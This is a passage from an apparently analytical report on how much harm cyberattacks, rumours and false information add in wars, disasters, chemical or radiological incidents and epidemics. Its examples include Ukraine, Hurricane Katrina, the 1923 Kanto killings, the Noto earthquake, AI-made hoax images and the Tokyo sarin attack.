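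Researchers also disagree about whether the messages persuaded people. Schulze and Kerttunen, in *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine*, judge that Russian information operations "fell on deaf ears" among Ukrainians and in the West. CSIS thinks Moscow undermined support for Ukraine in the Global South, but its evidence mostly shows the effort that went into the propaganda, such as networks of Facebook pages in Africa, not whether anybody changed their mind. Even if CSIS is right, a change of opinion in Mali or Sudan would matter for diplomacy but would not make an attack in Ukraine any deadlier.

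### Why was there so little public reaction?

Poor coordination explains why the operations had little effect on the battlefield better than it explains why they had little effect on the public. Attackers can spread a rumour about cash machines without timing it to an artillery barrage. They only need a banking app to fail the same afternoon, which they achieved in February 2022.

Good defence explains more. James Lewis, in CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, considers better-than-expected Ukrainian defences the primary reason Russian hacking had limited effect, and CSIS's *The Hidden War in Ukraine* stresses the help of allies. Quick repairs also left the public with less to react to, since people who will put up with six hours without power might not put up with six days. But people still read the warning on the foreign ministry's website and received the texts about cash machines, and network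 security can't explain why they stayed calm.

The war itself may explain that. By early 2022 Ukrainians had lived with fighting in the east for eight years, and they had heard for weeks that a full invasion might be coming. A threatening web page adds little to the fear of someone already deciding whether to leave Kyiv. After 24 February, the harm from bombardment and displacement was so large that nobody could have separated out the harm caused by a message. Kostyuk and Zhukov left Russia's five-day war against Georgia in 2008 out of their analysis partly because they, too, could not separate the effects of hacking from those of nearly simultaneous military operations.

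But the war can't explain everything. The 2015 outage hit towns hundreds of kilometres from the front, and Ukrainians do react to rumours. In February 2020, residents of Novi Sanzhary rioted over the arrival of evacuees from China after false reports that some were infected. The earlier operations may have had no audience. Experts told Kostyuk and Zhukov in 2015 that defacing a government website was unlikely to influence the general public, since fewer than half of Ukrainians were online and most of those used the internet only for social media. That is a weaker explanation for the text messages of 2022, which went straight to people's phones.

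Some effects may also have gone unmeasured. Bateman generally excluded defacements and blocked websites, the attacks most likely to carry a message, and found little data on morale, which Russian hacking could have worn down or strengthened. The CSIS severity scale measures damage to networks and, at its highest level, mass deaths, so it could not show whether bank customers were frightened. Maschmeyer's main evidence of public reaction to the power outages is the amount of newspaper coverage.

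We can still rule out large effects, because a run on PrivatBank or a mass flight from western Ukraine in 2015 would have been obvious without a study. Smaller effects remain possible, and some could still be detected. PrivatBank could compare cash withdrawals on Tuesday 15 February 2022 with those on earlier Tuesdays, and withdrawals by customers who received the false text with withdrawals by those who didn't. During the Kyivstar outage, people in the same town had different access to warnings on their phones depending on their operator. If the loss of warnings led to deaths, casualties should have been higher among Kyivstar's customers than among neighbours who used other operators.

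The data are very thin, but some explanations are better than others. Quick repairs account well for the weak response to the outages, and the approaching invasion accounts well for the weak response to the 2022 messages.

### What carries over to a country at peace?

Some of the technical lessons from Ukraine probably apply to other countries. Hackers need time to learn a system in secret whether or not its owner is at war, so an attacker would have the same trouble timing a serious blackout to match a message in Denmark or Canada. But a more automated grid might take longer to recover than Ukraine's did in 2015, when staff restored power by working Soviet-era equipment by hand. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also warns that Russia's unusual approach to cyberwar and the amount of foreign help Ukraine received, among other things that may have blunted its attacks, may be absent elsewhere.

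The public's reaction is much harder to generalize to other countries. In a peaceful country, a blackout blamed on foreign hackers would lead the news for days. Even the 2015 outage in Ukraine got more excited coverage in the West than in Ukraine. People who had never received a false text about their bank might be quicker to act on one, but with no army gathering at the border, they would also have less reason to believe it. We can't tell from the Ukrainian record which of these differences would matter more.

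## Do people panic in disasters, and how much harm do rumours do?

The Ukrainians who stayed calm in 2022 behaved much as people usually do in disasters. Sociologists have studied floods, fires and explosions systematically since the 1950s, and they have very rarely found crowds in panic. An attacker's frightening message will therefore probably not cause mass panic in a city. But false stories have led to killings after disasters even when nobody panicked.

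### What counts as panic

In everyday speech, "panic" can mean almost any strong fear and the behaviour that follows it, including a run on toilet paper, but disaster sociologists use the word more narrowly. Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, distinguish it from ordinary flight, in which people take their family along and may help strangers. Somebody who panics "flees without any consideration for others". A mother who carries her children down a smoky staircase is therefore fleeing, while a man who knocks them over to reach the door first is panicking. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, starts from a dictionary definition in which excessive fear leads to "injudicious efforts to secure safety", so the flight also has to be unwise.

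To panic, people also need some hope of escape. Quarantelli (2001) writes in *The Sociology of Panic* that miners trapped by a collapse don't panic, because they see no way out.

This definition excludes many costly reactions. The Americans who drove instead of flying after September 11 did not panic in this sense, and neither did most of the people who fled Hurricane Rita in September 2005. More than two million people left the Texas coast, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Many lived in areas that officials had not told people to evacuate. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) call this pattern an "evacuation shadow" in *Metaphors Matter*. The US National Hurricane Center attributed seven deaths directly to Rita and about 55 to its indirect effects, mostly the evacuation. The amplification factor in deaths was therefore nearly 9, even though there was no mass panic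 or hostile message.

### The field studies

Officials in disasters had much more trouble getting people to move than stopping them from running, according to field studies by the Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli and Dynes ran, then at Ohio State University. By 1971 its teams had completed nearly 100 studies of earthquakes, hurricanes, floods, explosions and toxic incidents in the United States and abroad. More than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana before Hurricane Carla in 1961, the largest American evacuation up to that time. But about 35% of residents stayed at home and another 22% went no further than elsewhere in their own community, although more than half had over four days' warning. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92% of family members left together.

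One of the two had studied panic for twenty years and could name only a handful of clear civilian cases involving more than three or four dozen people. They thought panic required an unusual combination of circumstances: people believe they are about to be trapped in a small space, the exits may be closing, the threat to life is sudden and direct, and those nearby abandon them. Three decades later, Quarantelli told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of panic.

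Staying calm can also be deadly. In 1977 a fire killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. Customers in its cabaret room filed calmly towards the exits at first, and Clarke argues that more of them would have survived if they had felt some urgency sooner. A hoaxer might have killed more people by telling that crowd the fire was a false alarm than by shouting "fire" a few minutes early.

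Press reports of mass panic are poor evidence that it happened. In 1973 Swedish radio broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear power station. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later described people fleeing. The survey that followed, which Quarantelli summarises, found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the programme and fewer than 1% had acted on it. It found nobody who had fled. A survey can easily miss a few dozen people, so some in southern Sweden may have fled, but the results rule out the exodus that newspapers described.

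### Why strangers help each other

The London bombings of July 2005 were a harder test than a slowly rising flood. Three of the four bombs exploded on underground trains, and survivors waited for rescuers in dark, smoky tunnels, mostly among strangers. The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher collected accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, with many of the accounts taken from newspapers and other published testimony, and counted what people said they and others had done. Many survivors had thought they might die, but they commonly reported mutual help and rarely reported selfish behaviour.

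Drury and his colleagues explain this with "shared identity". A bomb threatens everyone in the carriage, so passengers who had been ignoring each other begin to think of themselves as a group with a common fate. They expect help from one another and feel obliged to give it, which makes it easier to share water, queue or carry someone out. Other researchers have credited new "disaster communities", ordinary social norms or existing relationships. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* argues that shared identity can largely account for all three.

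The epidemiologist Anthony Mawson (2005) offers a rival explanation. He agrees that mass panic is uncommon, but thinks frightened people mainly seek out familiar people and places, sometimes by moving towards the danger. The Denver families who left together fit his account well, but the London survivors fit it less well because most of the people they helped were strangers. Both explanations may be right about different moments in the same emergency.

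If people cooperate in disasters largely because they share an identity, an attacker could do more damage with a message that divides them than with one that frightens them, because a common danger draws people together. The British Psychological Society's *The truth about panic* warns that shared identity is fragile and that creating divisions between people can undermine it. Its example is talk of "panic buying", which encourages shoppers to see each other as competitors. A rumour that some of the people in the shelter started the fire would presumably divide them much more deeply.

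### When officials expect panic

Officials who expect the public to panic often withhold information. As Quarantelli and Dynes described the reasoning, if people can't handle a warning, it seems safer to delay it until the last minute. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the utility's representatives failed to tell even government officials how serious the situation was because, Clarke writes, they wanted to reduce panic. According to Scientific American, some event marshals are told to report a fire to each other in code words so that the audience won't overhear and overreact. Delaying the audience's warning in this way would have been disastrous at the supper club.

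Clarke and Chess (2008) argue in *Elites and Panic* that elites fear panic, cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which is fair, since it rests on examples.

Hurricane Katrina is the best-known case of rumours doing harm in a disaster. After the levees broke in August 2005, newspapers and broadcasters reported that armed gangs had taken over New Orleans and that people were murdering adults and raping children in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands were sheltering. Later checks found the Superdome stories groundless. But within three days of the storm, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans had ordered police to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on rescue, and soldiers carrying assault rifles began searching flooded houses. By 13 September, more than 72,000 troops were working in the region,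 the largest deployment for any natural disaster in US history.

Tierney and colleagues conclude that the order to the police directly affected stranded people's chances of survival. It probably did, but they had no figures for abandoned rescues or resulting deaths. Their analysis was preliminary and used examples from two weeks of coverage in three newspapers, along with military press reports. They also acknowledge that nobody had solid data on how much looting took place. There was clearly some, and large-scale looting had followed Hurricane Hugo on the Caribbean island of St. Croix in 1989. Many of the troops also delivered food and rescued people, so the size of the deployment doesn't measure harm.

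On 4 September, police officers answering a radio call about shots fired at fellow officers opened fire on unarmed civilians at the Danziger Bridge, killing two and wounding four. The belief that the city was full of gunmen probably made the officers quicker to shoot, though it doesn't excuse them, and several later pleaded guilty.

### Where the evidence is weaker

Clarke admits that without a full survey of disasters, there is no statistical proof that chaotic panic is rare. The 700 field studies are an impressive collection, but researchers did not choose the cases at random, and the narrow definition of panic excludes much frightened behaviour from the count.

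Survivor accounts can also leave out selfish behaviour, because people who died can't report being pushed and those who climbed over others have good reason to keep quiet. In another study, Drury, Cocking and Reicher compared interviews with survivors of several emergencies. According to the BPS Research Digest's *Emergencies inspire crowd cooperation, not panic* (2009), they cautioned that survivors less willing to be interviewed might have given different accounts and that some of the events had happened more than twenty years earlier.

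Deaths in a crowd crush don't by themselves show that people panicked, because a crush can kill people who are behaving reasonably. Those at the back of a dense crowd can't see that somebody in front has fallen, and they keep moving. Eleven people died this way at a concert in Cincinnati in 1979, while others tried to form a protective ring around those on the ground. Barr, Drury and colleagues note in *Beyond 'stampedes'* that some writers cite a 1943 crush, which killed 173 people on the stairs of an air-raid shelter at Bethnal Green in London, as the one real exception to the rule that crowds don't panic.

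Some researchers still think panic plays a part. *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster* describes growing panic in the 2022 crush, which killed more than 150 people in an alley less than four metres wide. However, the width of the alley and the number of people in it could explain most of what happened. *Research on risk factors of human stampede in mass gathering activities* lists "panic mentality" in about 22% of one group of crushes and "competitive mentality" in about 65%. The group seems to contain only 23 events, so 22% would be five. The 65% figure is harder to dismiss, because people in some of these crowds often compete for space or free goods. But people competing for gifts at a charity event are not fleeing anything, so the figure is weak evidence about how crowds respond to an attack.

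False alarms about terrorism are closer to what an attacker might try to create. In *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022) found 126 of them in British news reports, 26 with good evidence that crowds had run. They coded the reports of those 26, along with 124 video clips, so their findings don't rely only on what survivors choose to say. Competitive behaviour was relatively rare, and there were few serious injuries. On Oxford Street in London in November 2017, hundreds of people fled after what seems to have been an argument between two men in an underground station. Ambulance crews treated sixteen people and took nine to hospital, and police stood down after about 90 minutes.

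In a much worse case that June, a crowd watching a football match on a screen in Turin, Italy, fled from an attack that wasn't happening, after robbers used pepper spray. More than 1,500 people were hurt, many by broken glass, and two women later died of their injuries. A false belief about an attack led to these injuries, whether or not people in the crowd showed consideration for others. The British alarms were more common when the official threat level was high and after indiscriminate Islamist attacks in Europe. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a rumour of a second attack would alarm people more easily in the weeks after a real one.

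The evidence is thinnest for radiation, germs and poisons, which people can't see. Most of the classic studies concern floods, storms and fires, where residents can look out of the window and check a rumour. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, which applied to a few thousand people. About 144,000 left. They mostly went in an orderly way, but one accident in which information was confused and incomplete can't tell us how residents would react to a deliberate release. (Surges of frightened patients at hospitals are a separate problem.)

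### The Iberian blackout

Power failed across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m., Spanish time, on 28 April 2025. Tens of millions of people lost electricity, and many soon lost phone and internet service. Claims of a cyberattack spread within hours. One message, made to look like a CNN report, falsely quoted Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, blaming Russia. Some politicians raised the possibility of an attack without evidence. António Costa, president of the European Council, said the same day that there was no sign of a cyberattack, and the next day the Spanish grid operator ruled out an intrusion into its control systems. Investigators later traced the collapse to a chain of failures involving excessive voltage.

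People behaved much as the disaster sociologists would have predicted. They walked home, volunteers directed traffic at junctions without lights, and rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Shops sold out of battery radios, candles and tinned food, which are sensible things to buy in a blackout. Most electricity customers had power again by the next morning.

Three members of a family in Galicia died from generator fumes during the blackout, and a fire apparently started by a candle killed a woman in Madrid. Some of this is reaction harm, but people needed light and power whatever had caused the blackout. The false claims seem to have added little harm, though nobody has compared people who saw them with people who didn't. The blackout also slowed the rumours by cutting off phones, so an attacker who wants to spread a frightening story about a blackout needs an audience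 that can still receive it.

### When a rumour blames somebody

On 1 September 1923 an earthquake struck the Kanto region of Japan around Tokyo and Yokohama, and the fires that followed burned much of both cities. About 105,000 people died or went missing. By that evening survivors were hearing rumours that Koreans, a poor minority whose country Japan ruled, were starting fires and poisoning wells. Over the next few days vigilantes set up checkpoints and made passers-by pronounce words that Koreans found difficult. They killed many of those who failed, along with some Chinese people and some Japanese with unfamiliar accents. Soldiers and police also killed Koreans.

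Officials helped spread the rumour. On 3 September the Home Ministry sent a message to local governments saying that Koreans were committing arson. The prime minister appealed for restraint on 5 September, and the killings subsided over the following days.

Nobody knows how many people died in the killings. The Justice Ministry counted 233 Korean victims, while Korean investigators counted more than 6,000. A Japanese government panel concluded in 2009 that the killings accounted for between one and several percent of the earthquake's total deaths, or at least a thousand people. Even 6,000 killings would give an amplification factor of only about 1.06, though the rumour behind them was one of the deadliest on record.

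The harm from the rumour is also easier to establish than in most cases, because the killers said why they were killing, and courts later tried some of them. But the rumour was not the only cause. People believed it because they already distrusted Koreans, and the authorities' endorsement made vigilantes feel permitted to act. There is no good evidence that a hostile power planted the story.

During wildfires in Oregon in September 2020, a false claim that left-wing activists were starting the fires led armed residents to set up roadblocks and question drivers. Sheriffs' offices complained that calls about the rumour were tying up their lines, and an FBI investigation found the rumour untrue. The roadblocks lasted days at most and killed nobody. Oregon had working police forces that publicly denied the rumour, which may explain much of the difference from Tokyo.

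### False calls for help and threats to helpers

After an earthquake hit the Noto Peninsula in Japan on 1 January 2024, people trapped under houses asked for help on the social network X. Others copied their messages or invented new ones, some apparently to earn money from views. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology examined about 1,100 rescue requests from the first 24 hours and judged roughly a tenth to be false. It had found almost no false ones after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake.

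Police later arrested a man from near Tokyo who had posted that he was trapped in a collapsed house. Officers had gone to the address and found nobody who needed rescuing. His post wasted their time while many other people were trapped, but no one has published how many hours rescuers lost in total or shown that anyone died because of the delay. Japanese authorities attributed 228 deaths to the earthquake itself and later recognised more than 400 others, from causes such as exhaustion and poor conditions after evacuation. Those figures alone put the factor (total deaths divided by direct deaths) above 2.7, but almost all of the excess appears to come from the hardships of displacement, not from false posts.

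A false claim about a flood can also have almost no effect on rescue work. After the Valencia floods of October 2024, people online insisted that hundreds of bodies lay in the underground car park of a shopping centre. Crews pumped it out and found none. They would have searched it even without the rumour. The rumour may, however, have deepened distrust of the official death toll.

After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024, rumours spread that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was seizing survivors' land and had spent its disaster money on migrants. On 12 October FEMA withdrew workers in parts of western North Carolina after a report that truckloads of armed militia were "hunting" them. It moved teams from door-to-door visits to fixed sites and resumed the visits within a few days. The Rutherford County sheriff's office found no truckloads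 of militia and determined that the threat had come from one armed man, whom it arrested.

Rumours about FEMA made the threat believable, and an exaggerated report about the threat led FEMA to pull back further than it needed to. Its caution was understandable, since it could not send staff door to door while it checked whether someone planned to shoot them. Survivors in remote homes may have waited longer for help, but nobody has published a count of the missed visits or of the harm that followed.

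### AI-made images

People now use AI to make fake images and videos during almost every large disaster. In January 2025, AI-made pictures showed the Hollywood sign in flames during the Los Angeles fires, which never reached it. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica that October, people shared fake videos of sharks in hotel pools and a destroyed airport, some with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora. Jamaica's information minister asked people to rely on official channels. The videos drew huge audiences, but view counts don't show whether anyone took a more dangerous road or ignored a warning because of them.

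A much smaller case provides better evidence of disruption. On the night of 3 December 2025, after a minor earthquake in north-west England, a picture that was probably AI-generated spread online, seeming to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the railway, stopped trains at about half past midnight and sent staff to inspect the bridge. They found it undamaged, and the line reopened at about two in the morning. The picture delayed 32 trains and hurt nobody.

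The Lancaster hoax was the work of an unknown person and may not count as an information operation. It added an hour and a half of closure and 32 delays. AI probably accounts for most of that harm. Somebody with photo-editing skills could have made the same picture by hand, but they would have had to do it late at night, within hours of an unexpected earthquake, for a joke.

### How rumours do harm without panic

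Neither the railway managers nor the officers in Noto panicked; they followed good rules using bad information. A manager who stops trains for 90 minutes accepts a small, certain disruption to avoid the chance of sending one onto a broken bridge, and would be right to do it again. People's habit of helping strangers protects passengers in a bombed train, but it can also lead a rescuer to an invented address. Even the Tokyo vigilantes were organised, and many seem to have believed that they were defending their neighbours.

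So attackers can do harm without making the public lose control. They need a false message that people can't quickly check and that would, if true, justify an action that takes up time or resources. An inspector can look at a bridge in an hour, but a rescuer may need all night to establish that a collapsed house is empty. A rescue team that can search ten houses in a night loses one search if a tenth of its calls are false. If half are false, it reaches only five houses where somebody is waiting.

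## How many unharmed people seek help after chemical, radiological and biological incidents?

Frightened people who crowd into a hospital can keep doctors from treating the badly hurt, much as false rescue calls in Noto kept searchers from people who were trapped. The problem is likely to be worst with poisons, radiation and germs, because people often can't tell whether they were exposed. A commuter who gets a headache an hour after a gas attack doesn't know whether the gas caused it, while someone who walks away from a bomb usually knows whether it hurt them.

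Emergency planners have long called people who seek care after little or no exposure the "worried well", though "low-risk patients" is fairer. Stone (2007), in *The "Worried Well" Response to CBRN Events* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cites a claim that they may outnumber genuine patients by as much as 20 to one. But Stone searched the literature and found no scientifically valid study of them. The familiar ratios come from rough counts in a few incidents.

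### Who were the patients in Tokyo?

On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Stone reports that 278 hospitals and clinics saw 5,510 patients, of whom 17 were critically ill, 37 severely ill and 984 moderately ill. Only 688 came by ambulance. The death toll has risen: Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, gives 12, Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020), in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, give 13, and Japan Today's *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2026) gives 14. The fourteenth death was probably that of a woman whom the gas left paralysed. She died in 2020, after her brother had cared for her for 25 years, according to ETtoday's *東京地鐵沙林毒氣事件31週年 副站長遺孀：憤怒至今無法平息* (2026).

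Several writers have dismissed most of the other 4,500 or so patients as unharmed. Stone collects estimates that 74%, 75% and 85% of all the patients had no effects of sarin. Stone also includes a claim that there were 9,000 "psychogenic" patients (people whose symptoms have a psychological cause), but that figure has no reference and is larger than the total number of patients.

Doctors at St. Luke's International Hospital, a few hundred metres from one of the stations, saw 641 people that day. *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, by Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, reports that five arrived with their heart or breathing stopped, and that the hospital admitted 106 more with mild to moderate symptoms. The remaining 530, or 83%, had only mild symptoms. That share is close to the usual estimates of the worried well, but these patients' own doctors counted them as victims. Stone suspects that some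 researchers simply labelled everybody who went home the same day as worried well.

Some of those who went home were ill. Doctors told one man, who was vomiting and having trouble seeing, that he had a cold. Another chose to go home after treatment and returned days later with kidney failure. When the same cult released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, killing seven people, 311 people went to hospitals or clinics, but another 277 had symptoms and did not seek care.

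### Screening a city and dosing a workforce

In September 1987, two men looking for scrap took apart a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had abandoned in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. It contained radioactive caesium-137, which glowed blue in the dark, and families passed fragments around as a curiosity. When a physicist recognised the danger two weeks later, officials began checking people at the Olympic stadium and cordoned off parts of the city overnight without explaining why. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reports that staff eventually checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. Twenty needed hospital treatment, and four of them died. A later IAEA report adds that 120 of the 249 had caesium only on their clothes or shoes.

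About 74% of those monitored went voluntarily, because they feared radiation. But officials required neighbours of the contaminated sites and people who had been in contact with the victims to attend. Others needed proof that they were not contaminated. Relatives shunned people from Goiânia, hotels threw out residents who had lost their homes in the clean-up, and sales of the state's main products fell by a quarter. According to Stone, the government issued about 8,000 certificates declaring people free of contamination, so even people who were not afraid could have had good reason to be checked.

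In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five (Belongia, Kieke and colleagues, 2005, *Demand for Prophylaxis after Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax Cases, 2001*). About 32,000 people began taking antibiotics as a precaution, according to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, although health officials recommended the full 60-day course for only about 10,300. Officials had advised most of the 32,000 to take the drugs because they had worked in or visited a building that might be contaminated, so the figure doesn't measure how many people sought treatment on their own.

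Some people elsewhere did ask for antibiotics against anthrax. Most of the Pennsylvania emergency physicians surveyed in *Patients' request for and emergency physicians' prescription of antimicrobial prophylaxis for anthrax* had received such requests, and a quarter of those physicians had prescribed the drugs. In a national poll that Stone cites, 2% of people said they had bought antibiotics. That would be several million Americans, but a share that small could come from a few mistaken answers.

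The ratios for these incidents depend mostly on which casualties we choose to count:

| Incident | People seen, checked or treated | Casualties | People per casualty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | 5,510 patients | 14 deaths | 394 |
| Tokyo | 5,510 patients | 54 critically or severely ill | 102 |
| Tokyo | 5,510 patients | 1,038 at least moderately ill | 5 |
| Goiânia | 112,000 checked | 4 deaths | 28,000 |
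| Goiânia | 112,000 checked | 249 contaminated | 450 |
| Anthrax letters | 32,000 started antibiotics | 5 deaths | 6,400 |
| Anthrax letters | 32,000 started antibiotics | 22 cases | 1,455 |

We can't use any of these ratios as an amplification factor, because going to a doctor is not in itself a harm. A scan with a radiation meter, for example, is quick and harmless. The people counted on the left of the ratio also did very different things, so the figures don't show that Brazilians in 1987 were ninety times as fearful as Japanese commuters in 1995.

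Researchers sometimes count the same people as injured in one study and unharmed in another. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, a survey of a global terrorism database, counts 5,500 non-fatal injuries from Tokyo, about 41% of all the non-fatal injuries it attributes to chemical attacks. If three quarters of those patients were unharmed, the survey overstates the injuries by about 4,100.

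### Why fear and poisoning look alike

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists 18 symptoms of sarin exposure, including headache, nausea, sweating, chest tightness and a racing heart. Stone notes that at least seven also appear in the standard psychiatric description of a panic attack, and that anxiety could produce almost all 18. The exception is pinpoint pupils, which a doctor can see but a frightened patient may not think to check for. Early anthrax resembles flu, and radiation sickness begins with vomiting and diarrhoea, which have dozens of more common causes.

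In Goiânia, about 5,000 of the first 60,000 people checked had symptoms such as vomiting, diarrhoea or rashes although they had not been near the caesium. Doctors call it mass psychogenic illness when symptoms spread through a group without a poison or germ causing them. The symptoms are as real as those of poisoning. But some of the 5,000 presumably had unrelated illnesses such as ordinary stomach upsets, and nobody recorded how common these symptoms were in Goiânia in a normal week.

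Doctors also missed real cases. Before anyone identified the caesium in Goiânia, hospitals there had diagnosed its first victims with a food allergy and a tropical disease. If trained staff could not recognise radiation sickness in their own patients, we can hardly call it irrational for a patient's neighbour to want a check. Checks can also be useful when they find nothing. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, voluntary monitoring found caesium in about 1% of people or fewer from April 2013 onwards, and *Towards a Long-Term Strategy for Voluntary-Based Internal Radiation Contamination Monitoring* suggests continuing it partly to relieve anxiety.

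### How a crowd delays treatment

Patients who act reasonably by seeking help can still endanger others by delaying their treatment. If 20 badly poisoned people reach a hospital at about the same time, and staff can assess and treat 40 patients an hour, the average wait is about 15 minutes. If 100 low-risk patients are mixed in at random and staff see everyone in order of arrival, it takes three hours to see all 120, and the average wait for a badly poisoned patient rises to an hour and a half.

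Sorting patients at the door removes most of this delay. If nurses can sort four people a minute, they finish in half an hour, and the badly poisoned patients wait little longer than they would have without the crowd. But if the nurses mistake two of the 20 for low-risk patients, those two wait behind the other 18 and among the 100, for an average of about an hour and three quarters. That is longer than they would have waited with no sorting. The delay therefore depends heavily on how well staff can tell frightened patients from poisoned ones, which is hardest in the first hours.

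The first report to reach St. Luke's hospital in Tokyo, at 8:16 a.m., was of an explosion, according to *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack*. The hospital received 500 patients within an hour, but hospitals did not learn that the poison was sarin until about 11 a.m. Even so, three of the five patients who arrived with their heart or breathing stopped recovered completely. Those patients were easy to identify, but a crowd is more dangerous for someone who needs care and looks no sicker than the others, or at a hospital with fewer staff. FEMA describes a train derailment that released chlorine near a hospital with only one physician on duty in its emergency department.

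### When protection does the damage

People can also hurt themselves while trying to stay safe. When Iraq fired missiles at Israel in early 1991, many Israelis expected chemical warheads, but the missiles carried conventional explosives. Israelis had gas masks and injectors of atropine, a nerve agent antidote that can poison someone who doesn't need it. Some injected themselves, and others were injured rushing to sealed rooms or went to hospital with acute fear. An emergency department might record all of them as unexposed, but those with atropine poisoning or a broken ankle had suffered reaction harm.

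Leaving home can be even more dangerous. Around Three Mile Island, dozens of people left for each person the governor had advised to go. People also fled the Indian city of Surat during a plague outbreak in 1994. But a healthy family that drives away unnecessarily usually loses little more than time and money. According to *Five-year post-disaster mental changes*, the advisory committee to the US president concluded that the main health effect of the Three Mile Island accident was on the mental health of residents and workers.

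At Fukushima, the government ordered about 81,000 people to leave, including frail patients in hospitals and nursing homes, some of whom died during the journey or soon afterwards. These deaths count as reaction harm, but the public had not panicked or ignored advice. The deaths don't prove that the evacuation was wrong, since staying would have exposed people to more radiation. But a slower and better-equipped move might well have been less risky for patients too ill to travel safely.

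Some of the harm takes years to appear. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, forced resettlement and fear of radiation led some people to drink or smoke more. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* argues that some deaths from suicide, cirrhosis and lung cancer could be indirect consequences of the accident and the measures that followed it. These deaths are very hard to count because people in the region also drank and smoked for other reasons.

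### What was left for a hostile message to add?

There is no good evidence that a hostile information operation produced the crowds in Tokyo or Goiânia. Rumours did spread in Goiânia on the night of 29 September, but people had also woken to find their streets cordoned off. Some newspapers compared the accident to Chernobyl, and officials gave reporters contradictory information. In the anthrax case, the US health secretary said on 4 October 2001 that there was "no terrorism". Nobody seems to have intended these errors to increase the harm.

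Israel in 1991 is a partial exception, because Saddam Hussein had publicly threatened the country with chemical weapons the year before. His threat may have done more than the missiles to make people use atropine. But Israelis also knew that Iraq had used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population, so they might have expected gas even without his threat.

Deliberate deception also accompanied the anthrax letters. Stone reports about 750 hoax letters that falsely claimed to contain anthrax, and says the public largely ignored them. Laboratories still had to deal with them. Illinois, which had no anthrax cases, processed 1,700 specimens. Hoaxes may account for some of that work, but worried people could also have sent in harmless powder without having received a threat. Separating the two would require the laboratory's record of why each specimen arrived.

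A hostile message could also have aimed to keep people away from treatment, which many already refused or stopped without one. *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax* (Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro et al., 2002) found that only 44% of the exposed people at six sites kept to the 60-day course of antibiotics. *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001* (Williams, Noviello et al., 2002) surveyed 100 postal workers and found that 94 had obtained antibiotics, 68 had started taking them and 21 of those 68 had already stopped. The reasons workers gave were side effects, early tests that had found no anthrax, and doubts that they had been exposed.

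Suppose an attacker had spread a story that the drugs were dangerous, and adherence had fallen from 44% to 34%. An investigator who saw only the second figure might blame the story for all 66% who didn't finish, when it had changed the behaviour of only 10%. Even that change might not have caused any deaths, since health officials reported no further anthrax cases at the sites where exposed people had begun taking antibiotics, although most of them never finished the course.

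## How much of an epidemic's toll can be put down to false information?

Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so a postal worker who stopped taking his antibiotics in 2001 endangered only himself. A false belief about a contagious disease can kill people who never held it, because someone who refuses a vaccine or flees an isolation ward may infect others. One estimate attributes 2,800 or more deaths in Canada over nine months to false beliefs. Such figures depend heavily on what researchers assume people would have done without those beliefs.

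### Is false information like a germ?

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses "infodemic" to mean an excess of information, true and false, during an outbreak. Its director-general said in early 2020 that fake news "spreads faster and more easily than this virus", as quoted in the Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023), an expert panel's report on science and health misinformation. This excess is a real problem because people looking for advice may have to pick it out from hundreds of contradictory claims.

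Critics object to treating information as a germ. Unlike a virus, a rumour has an effect only if people believe it and act on it, and belief depends on whom they already trust. In Liberia during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, distrust of the government was the most important predictor of believing false claims about the disease, according to *Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?* If distrust leads people both to believe a rumour and to avoid the clinic, removing the rumour may not bring many of them back.

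### Flight from Surat and methanol in Iran

In 1994, after heavy floods, an outbreak of what doctors took to be pneumonic plague struck the Indian city of Surat. More than 100,000 of the city's roughly 2 million people fled, according to *Health Communication during SARS*. Within two months, eight Indian states had reported 5,150 cases and 56 deaths. Neighbouring countries closed their borders to travellers and cargo from India, and airlines stopped flying to the country. *Socio-epidemiological determinants of 2002 plague outbreak in Himachal Pradesh, India* cites a WHO estimate that the outbreak cost India about $2 billion.

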